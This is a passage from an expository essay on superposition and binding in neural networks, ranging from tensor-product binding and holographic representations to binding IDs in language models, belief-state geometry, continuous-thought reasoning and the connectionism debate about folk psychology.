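Martin tried to replicate the 2014 experiment and found no units as selective as the original ones. List length had no effect on selectivity either. The networks failed to learn the hardest lists with the original settings, so Martin had to change the training method, and the replication was not exact. Martin couldn't explain the different results, but found that large starting weights like those in the original experiment give a network more selective units before training. Selective units seem to be one way to keep several words apart, and whether a network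 learns them seems to depend on details of its training.

In both experiments, the networks had practised holding several words at once. In *Standard feedforward neural nets cannot support cognitive superposition*, Vanegdom, Nikolaev and Garagnani tested networks without this practice. Each network had 20 input units, 20 hidden units and 20 output units, and activity flowed only from input to output. The networks learned each pattern separately. For example, they learned to turn on output units 1 to 5 when only input unit 1 was on, and output units 16 to 20 when only input unit 20 was on. The researchers then turned on both input units and checked whether all ten output units came on.

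In 75 trials across three versions of the experiment, the networks never produced the complete combined pattern, and accuracy averaged 36%. Vanegdom and colleagues attribute this to backpropagation, the standard training method, which adjusts every weight according to its effect on the error and so spreads each pattern over the whole hidden layer.

The experiment supports a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. In one version, the correct output was the same as the input. A network of the same size could reproduce any pair of patterns if each hidden unit passed on the value of one input unit. But many other sets of weights also work for one pattern at a time, and training on single patterns did not favor the ones that also work for pairs. The experiment is evidence about what networks learn from this kind of training, but it doesn't show that feedforward networks can't represent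 two things at once.

### Combinations, slots and timing

The most direct solution to the binding problem is a conjunctive code, which has a unit for each combination of properties, as the local code for coloured shapes does. The two pairings then turn on different units. A conjunctive code can also solve the problem of "wig" and "leg", because each string can have its own weight.

Giving each combination of properties its own unit takes many units. With 10,000 units, a network can distinguish 5,000 horizontal and 5,000 vertical dot positions if each unit stands for one coordinate, but only 100 of each if each unit stands for a point in the plane. Ten colours, ten shapes, ten sizes and ten textures need 40 units if each value has its own unit but 10,000 if each combination does, and most of those combinations may never occur. What the network learns about red squares also doesn't carry over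 to red circles, because the two have no units in common.

A coarse conjunctive code needs fewer units because each unit covers a range of combinations. For example, a unit might respond to any dot with a horizontal position from 1 to 4 and a vertical position from 6 to 9. If there are dots at (2, 7) and (5, 3), the unit comes on because the first dot is in its range. If the dots are at (2, 3) and (5, 7), it stays off because neither is. The unit helps to distinguish the two pairings, although it doesn't give the exact position of either dot. Like other forms of coarse coding, this fails when many items are close together.

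Another solution is to use slots. A network could have a separate group of units for each object's colour and shape, as in Hinton and colleagues' agent and patient modules. But the number of slots is fixed, so a network with four slots can't represent five objects at once.

Knowledge about the contents of one slot also doesn't automatically apply to another. If a network has learned to recognise chimpanzees in its agent module, it needs another set of weights, or a copy of the first, to recognise them in its patient module. The network also needs a rule for which object goes in which slot, because otherwise the same scene could produce two quite different states.

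Von der Malsburg and others proposed that the brain uses timing to mark which properties belong together. To represent a red square and a blue circle, the units for red and square would fire together, then the units for blue and circle, and the cycle would repeat. For a blue square and a red circle, the blue unit would fire with the square unit and the red unit with the circle unit. The network needs only four units and can bind any two properties, including combinations it has never encountered.

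The network can hold only as many objects as there are separate moments in a cycle. If a cycle lasts 25 milliseconds and later neurons need 5 milliseconds to separate one burst of firing from the next, the limit is five objects. The neurons for colour and shape may also be far apart and have no direct connection, and it is unclear how they could keep such precise time for several seconds. The scheme avoids the superposition catastrophe only by never representing both objects in a single state. The activation vector contains only a red square at one moment and only a blue circle a little later.

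### Binding by multiplication

*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) showed how a single vector can hold several pairings at once. The method represents a structure as a set of roles, such as "agent" or "first letter", each paired with a filler. To bind a filler to its role, the network multiplies their patterns instead of adding them.

For the coloured shapes, let the shapes be the roles and the colours the fillers:

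red = (1, 2), blue = (3, 1)
square = (0.6, 0.8), circle = (0.8, −0.6)

The two shape vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. To bind red to square, multiply each number in the vector for red by each number in the vector for square, and write the products in a grid with one row for each number in red. This grid is the outer product, or tensor product, of the two vectors. Do the same for blue and circle, and add the two grids:

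| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Red bound to square | 0.6, 0.8 | 1.2, 1.6 |
| Blue bound to circle | 2.4, −1.8 | 0.8, −0.6 |
| Sum | 3, −1 | 2, 1 |

The network represents the scene by giving four binding units the values 3, −1, 2 and 1. For a blue square and a red circle, the values would be 2.6, 1.8, 2.2 and −0.4, so the two scenes no longer have the same representation.

To find the colour of the square, take the inner product of each row with the square vector:

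3 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = 1
2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2

The result is (1, 2), which is red. The same calculation with the circle vector gives (3, 1), which is blue. Each of the four units contributes to both pairings, but the colours come back without error. (Whether the pairings inside such a sum have effects of their own is a separate dispute.)

The calculation recovers the colours exactly because the square and circle vectors are at right angles. If they were 60 degrees apart, the same calculation for the square would give red plus half of blue, or (2.5, 2.5). Smolensky calls this error "intrusion". Features with overlapping directions interfere in the same way, and the remedy is similar. As long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, each role has another vector that recovers its filler exactly. For example, if square is (1, 0) and circle is (0.5, 0.87), the vector (1, −0.57) has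 an inner product of 1 with square and approximately 0 with circle, so it recovers the square's colour.

Several of the earlier solutions turn out to be special cases of Smolensky's method:

| Filler | Role | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One unit for each | One unit for each | A unit for every combination |
| A pattern over many units | One unit for each | Separate slots |
| A pattern over many units | A pattern over many units | Every binding can use every unit |

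The input layer of NETtalk, the network that read English aloud, belongs in the top row. It had seven letter positions, each with a separate unit for every letter.

A network that represents roles as patterns has no fixed number of slots. It can recover every filler exactly if it has at least as many role units as roles in use. As more roles are added beyond that number, errors increase gradually, whereas a network with four slots must leave out a fifth item.

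Tensor products need many units. A network with 100 units for colour and 100 for shape needs 10,000 binding units. If a scene contains two squares, one red and one blue, the role "square" has two fillers, so the network must also record where each square is. With another 100 units for position, a product of all three needs a million units. In nested structures, such as "Mary thinks that chimpanzees like onions", each level multiplies the number of units again.

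The binding problem can also recur when a network represents several structures at once. Smolensky considers the strings "ab" and "cd", with "first letter" and "second letter" as the roles. If a network adds the two strings' representations together, the sum contains a and c as first letters and b and d as second letters, which is identical to the sum for "ad" and "cb".

Better roles can prevent this. If the role of a is "followed by b" and the role of c is "followed by d", the two pairs of strings have different sums. But if each letter's role is defined by the letters on both sides of it, "aaa" and "aaaa" have the same set of bindings. Tensor products therefore preserve only the pairings that the chosen roles express.

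### Keeping the vector the same size

In the 1990s, Tony Plate developed holographic reduced representations, which bind two vectors without producing a larger one. The method takes the same grid of products and adds the products along each diagonal, wrapping around at the edges. The grid for the red square and blue circle has the rows (3, −1) and (2, 1), so its diagonals give 3 + 1 = 4 and −1 + 2 = 1. The result, (4, 1), has two numbers, like the original vectors. The opposite pairing gives (2.2, 4).

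The two scenes still have different representations, but some information is lost. Each colour takes two numbers, so two numbers aren't enough to recover every possible pair of colours exactly. The method works with long, mostly random vectors, where the errors tend to cancel out. It recovers a noisy version of the filler, which the network then matches to the closest stored item.

The amount of noise is easy to calculate in a related scheme, where every vector is a list of +1s and −1s. To bind a role to a filler, the network multiplies their vectors unit by unit. To recover the filler, it multiplies the sum of the bound pairs by the filler's role vector. The role cancels because 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 are both 1, while the other pairs turn into random noise. The network then takes the inner product of the result with every stored item.

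If there are n units and k pairs, the right item scores n on average. Wrong items average 0, but each typically scores about √(kn) above or below that. With 1,000 units and 10 pairs, the right item scores about 1,000 and wrong ones typically score about 100 above or below 0, so mistakes are very rare. With 100 pairs, the typical wrong score grows to about 316 above or below 0. If there are 1,000 possible items, the highest wrong score will then often be as high as the right one.

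A tensor product could hold all 100 pairs without error, but it would need at least 100 role units, and so 100,000 binding units instead of 1,000. The fixed-size schemes are also better suited to complex structures, because a bound pair is the same size as its parts and can fill another role without making the vector longer. But each additional pair adds noise, and a deep structure may contain many pairs.

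### How language models pair names with facts

A transformer keeps a separate vector for each token, but it still has to represent which vectors belong together. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studies this with short texts about where people live. One text places Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai capital, without naming either city. If the model is asked which city Bob lives in, it should answer "Bangkok". The pairing of Bob with Thailand is new, so the model can't have stored it in its weights during training and must represent it in its activations.

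Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model marks both members of a pair with the same binding ID, a vector that depends on whether the pair is the first, the second and so on. The activations at the tokens for a name and a country in pair k would then be

name vector + name ID for pair k
country vector + country ID for pair k

To answer a question about Bob, the model would look for the country whose ID matches Bob's.

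They tested this by changing the activations of LLaMA-30b, a language model from Meta. In one experiment, they replaced the activations at the first country's token with those for a different country in the same position in another text. The model then gave the new country's capital when asked about the first person, and its answers about the second person stayed the same. In another experiment, they changed the position information so that the two names appeared to have swapped places in the text. This had almost no effect, so the model wasn't simply matching each name with the nearest country.

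The strongest test altered the IDs themselves. Feng and Steinhardt used 500 samples to estimate the average difference between activations for the second country and the first. Averaging removes what is specific to each country and leaves the difference between the IDs. They added this difference to the first country's activations and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the two IDs. They did the same for the names. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original text:

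| Change to the activations | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' IDs | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the names' IDs | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Random vectors of the same length in place of both | 97% | 100% |

Swapping one set of IDs reversed the model's answers, and swapping both restored them. This is much better evidence than a decoder that can read the pairing, because it shows that the model uses the IDs.

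Adding IDs preserves the pairing because the transformer adds each ID to a separate vector, whereas adding the four property vectors together lost it. If the model summed the vectors for both names and both countries, it would also sum their IDs and lose the pairing again. The model's total state represents both facts, but the method relies on keeping the names and countries at different tokens.

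The IDs seem to be quite general. In texts with three pairs, where guessing would be right 33% of the time, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the IDs with ones estimated from other tasks. The model was right 71% of the time with IDs from a task about coloured shapes. With IDs from texts that listed all the names before any of the countries, it was right 87% of the time, almost the same as the 88% with IDs from the original task. Accuracy fell to 47% with IDs from short biographies and to 31% with random vectors.

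The IDs also lie in a continuous subspace. Adding or extending ID vectors usually produced other vectors that worked as IDs, but when the IDs for two pairs were too close together, the model couldn't tell the pairs apart. Interference can therefore cause binding errors even in a system that can mark pairings.

Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, LLaMA and Pythia, and swapping IDs worked more reliably in larger models. On one question-answering task, the model used a different mechanism, which appeared to bind one item directly to the other without an ID. Their experiments show how a model uses binding information that is already in its activations but not how it creates the IDs. They also used texts with only two or three pairs, so they could barely test items in the middle of a list.

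*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models with between 2 billion and 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. A mechanism based on the order of the pairs worked well for pairs near the beginning or end of the text but became imprecise and unreliable for those in the middle. If neighbouring pairs in a long list have similar IDs, this fits Feng and Steinhardt's finding that similar IDs interfere with each other.

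The models compensated for this with two other mechanisms. Suppose a text lists what a dozen people like, and the question is "Who likes figs?" The positional mechanism looks up the person in the same place in the order as figs. The lexical mechanism looks up the person whose representation carries information about figs. The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer directly to the person's name. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms gave sharper signals than the positional one, and the models combined all three.

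The lexical mechanism resembles a conjunctive code in that it combines information about both members of a pair in one place. A researcher who found only the positional mechanism could predict a model's answers well for short lists but badly for long ones. Even if altering an ID changes the answer, other information may also link the pair.

### Binding errors with images

The binding problem is harder for some vision-language models, which process both images and text. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, turns an image into one vector and a caption into another, then compares their directions. If a caption's vector were only the sum of its words' vectors, "a red square and a blue circle" would have the same vector as "a blue square and a red circle". Training on ordinary captions may do little to prevent this, since a list of what is in a picture is usually enough to find the right caption.

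In 2022, Tristan Thrush and colleagues tested CLIP and similar models on Winoground, a set of 400 items. Each item has two images and two captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". None of the models did much better than chance at matching the captions to the images, though people found the task fairly easy. Some items are difficult for other reasons, such as unusual images, so not every mistake was a binding error.

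Declan Campbell and colleagues tested more capable models in 2024, including ones that answer questions about images in words. The models had more trouble finding an object among many others when only a combination of features distinguished it. They also made more mistakes describing scenes in which the objects' features were easy to mix up. People make similar mistakes when they see a display for only a fraction of a second. They may report a red X when the display contained a red O and a blue X. Both studies tested models that are now old, so current models may make far fewer of these errors.

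## Both, either or in between: what a mixed state represents

A model that mixes up the colours of a square and a circle may still represent that both colours are there. A state that combines the patterns for red and blue could mean that both are present (the conjunction reading), that one of them is present but it is unclear which (uncertainty), or that something is purple (blend). "Several representations at once" can mean any of these, and evidence for one reading is not evidence for the others.

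### Red, blue and purple

Suppose a network has two colour units, with (1, 0) for red and (0, 1) for blue. The point halfway between them is (0.5, 0.5). Ivanitskiy and colleagues treat mixtures of these two vectors as purples, but the same vector can be read as both colours, either colour or a colour in between, depending on how the network uses it. If the network reaches for one object for every unit above 0.4, it reaches for two objects, which fits "both". If it picks red with a probability equal to the first unit's value, and blue otherwise, it picks each colour half the time, which fits "either". If it releases red and blue paint in proportion to the two values, the result is purple paint, which fits "in between".

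The activation vector is identical in all three cases, so it alone can't determine which reading is correct. That depends on how later processing uses the vector, just as the bell gave the draught detector's third unit its connection with draughts.

The length of the vector isn't enough to tell these meanings apart either. A network could use (1, 1) for "both" and (0.5, 0.5) for "one or the other", but (0.5, 0.5) could also mean that two faint patches are present. Many networks also rescale each vector to a standard length before the next layer uses it, which makes (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) the same.

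The three readings do predict different behaviour:

| | Both are present | One is present, unclear which | Purple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects the network reaches for | Two | One | One |
| Answer when it must name a colour | Red or blue, and either is right | Red or blue, and half the answers are wrong | Purple |
| Effect of learning that nothing is red | Red disappears and blue stays as it was | Blue becomes certain | None |

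The last row is the most useful, because a network that names red half the time might be representing either uncertainty between red and blue or both colours at once. Evidence against one colour is evidence for the other only if the state represents uncertainty. If a network enters the same state in all three situations and always responds in the same way, there may be no fact about which one it represents.

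Neuroscientists face the same ambiguity. Zemel and Dayan (1998), in *Distributional Population Codes and Multiple Motion Models*, pointed out that most studies assumed that a group of neurons represents one definite value, such as a direction of motion. Their activity might instead represent several values, as when one sheet of dots slides across another, or uncertainty about a single value. Sahani and Dayan (2003), in *Doubly Distributional Population Codes*, argued that the few existing proposals for encoding uncertainty did not distinguish it from the presence of several stimuli, and proposed a code that could represent both.

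In the colour example, one unit for each possible situation would be enough to separate them:

| What the network represents | Neither | Red only | Blue only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are present | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Exactly one is present, unclear which | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Each has a 50% chance, independently | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the last two rows, red and blue each have a 50% chance of being present. A network that stored only those two probabilities could not distinguish the rows.

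A network can also represent uncertainty without ever being in a mixed state. *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* (2024) sorts proposals into three families, including neural sampling codes. In these proposed codes, each momentary pattern is a single guess, and how much the guesses vary over time represents the uncertainty. A network that was unsure about the colour would switch between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Averaging its activity over time would give (0.5, 0.5), a state the network was never in.

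### Half-heard words

The psychologist Michael Spivey holds that the mind spends most of its time between settled interpretations, in states partly consistent with several of them. *Continuous attraction toward phonological competitors* (Spivey, Grosjean and Knoblich, 2005) reports an experiment in which 42 students saw two pictures in the top corners of a screen and heard a word that told them which one to click. In some trials the names of the pictures began alike, such as "candle" and "candy", and in others they were quite different, such as "candle" and "jacket". The word began half a second after the pictures appeared, when the hand was usually already moving.

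When the names were alike, the mouse stayed between the pictures for longer before turning towards the correct one. Its path averaged 30.4 cm, compared with 26.7 cm when the names were different. These figures exclude trials where the student clicked the wrong picture.

Averaging direct paths with sharp detours can also produce a gentle curve, so the researchers measured how far each path bent towards the wrong picture. They used a statistic that exceeds 0.555 when measurements fall into two groups. It was 0.381 for similar names and 0.366 for different ones. The distributions for the two kinds of trial also had nearly the same shape, so similar names seem to have made most paths bend a little more, rather than making a few bend a lot.

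Van der Wel, Eder and colleagues (2009), in *Trajectories emerging from discrete versus continuous processing models in phonological competitor tasks*, showed that such curves don't require a mixed state in word recognition. In their model, the hand starts straight up the screen, and recognising the word triggers a second movement towards the target, which the motor system blends with the first. If similar names delay recognition, the path curves more, even though the motor system receives only the correct word.

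The reply by Spivey, Dale and colleagues, *Do Curved Reaching Movements Emerge From Competing Perceptions?* (2010), cites an experiment that the model can't easily explain. Kukona and colleagues put the target, such as a goat, at the top centre of the screen, with a ghost on one side and a pickle on the other. Both movements in the model would go straight up, but people's paths bent towards the ghost. Spivey and colleagues instead propose that the hand follows a weighted average of two movement commands. With weights of 0.5 each, the hand heads for the midpoint between the pictures, and as one weight rises to 1, the path curves towards its picture. They concede that some changes of mind are discrete. When a square changed colour after people had started moving towards it, about 90% of the paths had a sharp angle.

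Even if the weighted average is right, a state on its way to an interpretation need not represent every candidate. A ball that rolls into one of two valleys passes through points between them, and those points don't stand for either valley. But the ghost picture affected the hand before word recognition had finished, so something outside word recognition responded to the partial state. This is some evidence that the state is used, which Harding's conditions require.

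It is harder to say what the state represented. The hand's movement towards a point with no picture suggests a blend, but nobody clicked there, and the final choice fits uncertainty better. Making requests for the candle rare could test this. Paths to the candy should then bend less if the partial state represents probabilities, but as much as before if only the sound of the word matters.

### Beliefs as points in a triangle

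Uncertainty is easier to study in a small network whose data come from a known process, because researchers can calculate the right probabilities. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and outputs the letters A, B and C. Each state outputs its own letter 77% of the time and each of the others 11% of the time. The process stays in the same hidden state 90% of the time. Someone who sees only the letters can never be completely sure which hidden state the process is in.

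The best an observer can do is keep a belief state, a list of the probabilities of the hidden states given the letters so far. After each letter x, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of state j:

new bⱼ = Σᵢ bᵢ Tᵢⱼ(x) / P(x)

Tᵢⱼ(x) is the probability that the process, when in state i, outputs x and moves to state j. Dividing by P(x), the probability that the observer gave to x, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. An observer who starts with one-third for each state updates to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075) after seeing A. If B comes next, the belief becomes (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

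Because the three probabilities add up to 1, every belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. The beliefs that the Mess3 letters can produce form a fractal inside this triangle. The researchers trained a transformer with four layers and 64 numbers per vector to predict the next letter, without telling it about hidden states. They then fitted a linear map from its final residual stream to the correct beliefs. Under this map, the activation vectors for different sequences reproduced the fractal in a plane, with an average squared error of about 0.0004.

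The match appeared gradually during training, and it held when the researchers fitted the map to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The match therefore did not come from fitting a flexible map to many dimensions.

The conjunction reading makes no sense here because the process is only ever in one hidden state. There is also no fourth state in the middle of the triangle for a blend to represent. The uncertainty reading also explains the network's output. With the belief (0.36, 0.59, 0.05), the next letter should be A with probability 35%, B with 50% and C with 15%.

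For Mess3, however, the belief can also be calculated from these letter probabilities. A network trained to predict letters needs the letter probabilities anyway, so the triangle might reflect only those. Stronger evidence comes from a process that outputs two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they don't. It has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit, but the network still represented them differently. Distances between its activation patterns matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95 (a perfect match would be 1), compared with 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions. The whole arrangement appeared only when the researchers combined the vectors from all the layers.

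The experiments did not test whether the networks update these beliefs as Bayes' rule requires, or what happens if someone alters a belief. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the networks contain this information than that they use it.

### Separate beliefs in separate subspaces

A language model has to deal with many uncertain things at once, such as the topic of a text and the grammar of the current sentence. Five hidden variables with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so a belief about all the combinations can vary in 242 dimensions. Five separate beliefs, one for each variable, need only 2 dimensions each, or 10 altogether.

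The separate beliefs lose no information if the variables remain independent once the observer has seen the data, but otherwise they can lose a great deal. Suppose an object is equally likely to be a red square or a blue circle. Separate beliefs about colour and shape would give 50% to each colour and 50% to each shape. Multiplying them would give 25% to a red circle, which is impossible.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which arrangement a transformer learns. They ran five processes side by side and gave each of the 432 possible combinations of outputs its own token. Nothing in the tokens showed that there were five processes. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the 120-dimensional residual stream. These dimensions formed five nearly perpendicular planes, one for each process.

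The five planes in this network's state together represent a conjunction, because they carry beliefs about five things at the same time. A point within any one plane represents uncertainty about just one of those things.

The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which made the beliefs about the processes depend on one another. If a token is surprising for one process, it is more likely to be noise, so it is also weaker evidence about the others. Separate beliefs can't represent this dependence, yet the networks learned them first, within a few hundred training steps. With a lot of noise, the networks later used more dimensions and predicted better. Early in training, a network may therefore represent two things as independent when they aren't independent in its data.

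It is less clear how far this extends to ordinary language. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a model on text planted with a hidden variable that had eight states arranged in a ring. A linear map recovered a noisier version of the ideal observer's beliefs from the model's residual stream. The map worked poorly on a control model that had not learned from the planted text, though it still guessed the current state better than chance.

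Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for triangles of this kind in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B, where nobody had deliberately created any. In 5 of 13 candidate groups of features, a position in the triangle (or its equivalent with four corners) predicted the next word better than any single feature did. None of three randomly assembled groups passed this test. Only one of the five groups also allowed Levinson to change the model's output as expected by moving its state towards a corner. The corners of that triangle seemed to stand for first, second and third person, but its predictive advantage held only near the corners, not in the interior, where a mixture should matter most.

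### Several search paths in one vector

Language models often solve problems by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Each step commits the model to particular words. In Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model instead feeds its last activation vector back in as the next input. Such a vector, called a continuous thought, might represent several possible lines of reasoning at once.

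*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can work for a search problem. The input consists of a list of one-way links between nodes, a starting node, and two candidate nodes, exactly one of which can be reached from the start. In the paper's construction, the thought after c steps is the sum of the vectors for every node reachable from the start in at most c links, rescaled to length 1.

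Suppose S links to P and Q, P links to U, and Q links to V. The thoughts are then

after one step: (s + p + q) / √3
after two steps: (s + p + q + u + v) / √5

To choose between V and an unconnected node W, the model compares their inner products with the second thought. V scores 1/√5, or about 0.45, and W scores 0, so the model chooses V. At each step, attention finds every link from a node already in the sum and adds the node it leads to.

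A two-layer transformer with suitable weights can provably solve the problem in about as many steps as the longest route it might need. The best known method for a fixed-depth transformer that writes out its steps may need a number of them proportional to the square of the number of nodes, though nobody had proved that written steps must take longer. The construction also gives each node a direction perpendicular to all the others, so the nodes don't interfere and there can be no more of them than dimensions.

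In the construction by Zhu and colleagues, the thought is a conjunction, meaning that S, P, Q, U and V are all reachable. Their comparison to a quantum superposition suggests uncertainty, but if the link from Q to V turned out to be a mistake, U would be no more reachable than before.

The researchers also trained a two-layer model from scratch on problems that took three or four steps. It was almost always right, whereas a model of the same size that wrote out its steps was right about 75% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. As in the construction, its continuous thoughts were closer to the vectors for reachable nodes than to those for other nodes. But nodes that the search had just reached had more weight than earlier ones, and those on the best route had the most. This looks more like a search that prioritizes some nodes than a plain list of reachable ones.

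*Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation for why training doesn't collapse the thought onto one route. In a simplified version of the model, how strongly it follows links from the current nodes stays bounded during training, so its attention never becomes sharp enough to discard the other routes.

Models that start from ordinary language training seem to behave differently. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, looked for states that encode a distribution over possible continuations, which is closer to the uncertainty reading. They removed the continuous thoughts from models and measured accuracy on the same kind of search problem:

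| Model | With continuous thoughts | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, adapted after language training | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M, adapted after language training | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Two-layer model trained from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |

The adapted models used a shortcut. The final answer was already the strongest candidate at the first thought, and later thoughts mostly repeated it. In the model trained from scratch, the correct next node was strongest, but other neighbouring nodes also kept substantial probability. This model's drop in accuracy shows that it needed the thoughts, but not that the thoughts had to contain several paths.

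Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tested a method that needs no extra training and feeds a model a weighted mixture of word vectors. In QwQ-32B, replacing the mixture with its most likely word barely changed the activations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996. This is weak evidence about whether the model can use a mixture, because the mixtures were already close to single words. On average, they were about as uncertain as a mixture with 96% of its weight on one word and 4% on another.

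Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, also found that adapted models rarely needed their continuous thoughts for logic problems. They trained models that could answer with or without these thoughts, so that both ways of answering had the same training, and the two differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The apparent benefit of parallel search in these models therefore seems to come from their training. The models did need the thoughts for arithmetic problems, and the researchers could recover a standard step-by-step solution for 65% to 93% of correct answers.

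*LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) gives the best evidence against a general collapse. It reports that the continuous thoughts of a model trained with a different method spread their support over three or four solution paths on average. But the alternative paths in the arithmetic problems were all valid solutions, so a vector that supports several of them may represent several correct routes, as in Zhu and colleagues' construction, without representing any doubt about which one is right.

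## Whether superposed representations have separate effects

When a continuous thought carries three solution paths, the model's answer might result from one of them, from all three, or from a process that doesn't depend on any particular path. The same uncertainty arises whenever one state carries several representations over the same units. The network's next step depends on each unit's activation value, and representations that share units don't have separate values, so perhaps only the total state has effects. Philosophers have disagreed about this in two debates, about beliefs and about the parts of a structured thought.

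### An argument against beliefs

People usually explain each other's actions by beliefs and desires, a practice philosophers call folk psychology. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) that if certain networks are the right account of human memory, beliefs do not exist.

They start from two features of ordinary explanations. First, people can gain or lose beliefs one at a time. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Second, a person can have a belief or desire that plays no part in a particular action. Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she can do both at her office. If she goes there, she may be acting on either desire or both, and we assume that there is a fact about which.

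Beliefs work the same way in their example of Inspector Clouseau. The butler says he stayed at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. He could conclude from either belief that the butler is lying, and he may have used only one.

The argument then has three premises:

1. Folk psychology treats beliefs as discrete inner states with contents, any of which can cause an act on one occasion and be idle on another.
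2. A network with widely distributed storage has no discrete state for each belief, so it makes no sense to ask which stored belief was at work.
3. If such networks are the right account of belief and memory, nothing in us is enough like a belief, as folk psychology describes it, to count as one.

Most earlier models of memory fitted folk psychology well. In a semantic network, for example, each proposition, such as "cats have paws", has its own node with labelled links to the concepts it involves. Deleting the node deletes that one memory, and a search can end without activating it.

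Ramsey and colleagues defended only the conditional claim and took no position on whether the brain works like a distributed network. They also limited the claim to networks offered as psychological theories. A network that merely served as the hardware for a semantic network would not count against the existence of beliefs.

### Sixteen propositions and then seventeen

Ramsey and colleagues illustrated the argument with a network that judged 16 propositions true or false. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Half of the input units encoded the subject of a proposition and the other half encoded the predicate. These are some of the codes:

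| Proposition | Subject units | Predicate units | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | 1 |
| Fish have fins | 11110000 | 00001100 | 1 |
| Dogs have fins | 11000011 | 00001100 | 0 |
| Cats have fins | 11001100 | 00001100 | 0 |
| Fish have eggs (Network B only) | 11110000 | 11001000 | 1 |

Training stopped once the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also generalised, classifying "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither was in its training set.

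Network B was trained on the same propositions as Network A plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and Ramsey and colleagues could not identify any part of the difference as the new belief. Every answer depended on many weights, and every weight helped to store many propositions. They also claimed that connectionist theory could not describe anything common to the networks that store "Dogs have fur", although folk psychology treats everyone who believes it as alike in one respect.

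The example is weaker evidence against discrete beliefs than it seems. The first two predicate units are on for eggs and off for every other predicate, so changing the eight weights from them to the hidden units does not affect the 16 original answers. If, for each hidden unit in Network A, we set its two weights from these units to add up to its weight from the sixth predicate unit, "Fish have eggs" produces exactly the same hidden pattern as "Fish have fins", so the network accepts it. The network also rejects "Dogs have eggs" and "Cats have eggs", because it rejects the corresponding propositions about fins.

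So Network A can gain one belief without changing any of the others, although ordinary training doesn't do it that way. The method relies on input units that no other proposition uses, and the coding provides them only by accident. It also doesn't show that one stored proposition can be causally active while another is not, which is the harder half of the argument.

The claim that such networks have nothing in common is also doubtful. Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks had different weights and different numbers of units, yet their hidden patterns were arranged in nearly the same way. Ramsey later revised this part of the argument.

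### Can one stored memory be idle?

One reply concerns stored beliefs, which a network keeps in its weights whether or not it is using them. Each belief might have a discrete code that is hard to see. A computer may scatter a sentence across many memory addresses, but someone who knew the system could still erase that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that they couldn't rule out such a code and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought it was up to their critics to show that one was likely.

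Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts that distributed networks have no separate part for each proposition but argues that a representation could be spread over many weights and still have effects. Egan compares such a representation to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which has a distinct role in genetics even if the chemical structure that realises it has no special role in biochemistry.

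Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, attack the principle that if the units and connections that encode one representation are active, so is every other representation they encode. They think the argument relies on this principle. They built a counterexample, which Egan describes as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation. Ramsey answered that the discrete features of their model were not truly distributed and that its distributed features were not really discrete.

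That answer works less well for the network that linked two faces to two names. Every weight in that network stores both pairings, yet the second pairing adds nothing to the output when the first face appears. If we subtract the second pairing from the weights, they become 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The first face still produces (3, 1), and the second face now produces nothing. When the input to the original network is (1, 0), halfway between the faces, both pairings contribute to the output. The first adds (1.5, 0.5) and the second adds (0.5, 1.5).

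A defender of the argument could say that the second memory always plays a part, since its effects on individual connections cancel out instead of being zero. But Clouseau's hotel belief could affect thousands of synapses without making any difference to what he concludes, and most people would say that it played no part. A bigger limitation is that the face network only adds. In Network A, the hidden units apply a sigmoid to their totals, so the contributions of two memories to the output generally don't separate so cleanly.

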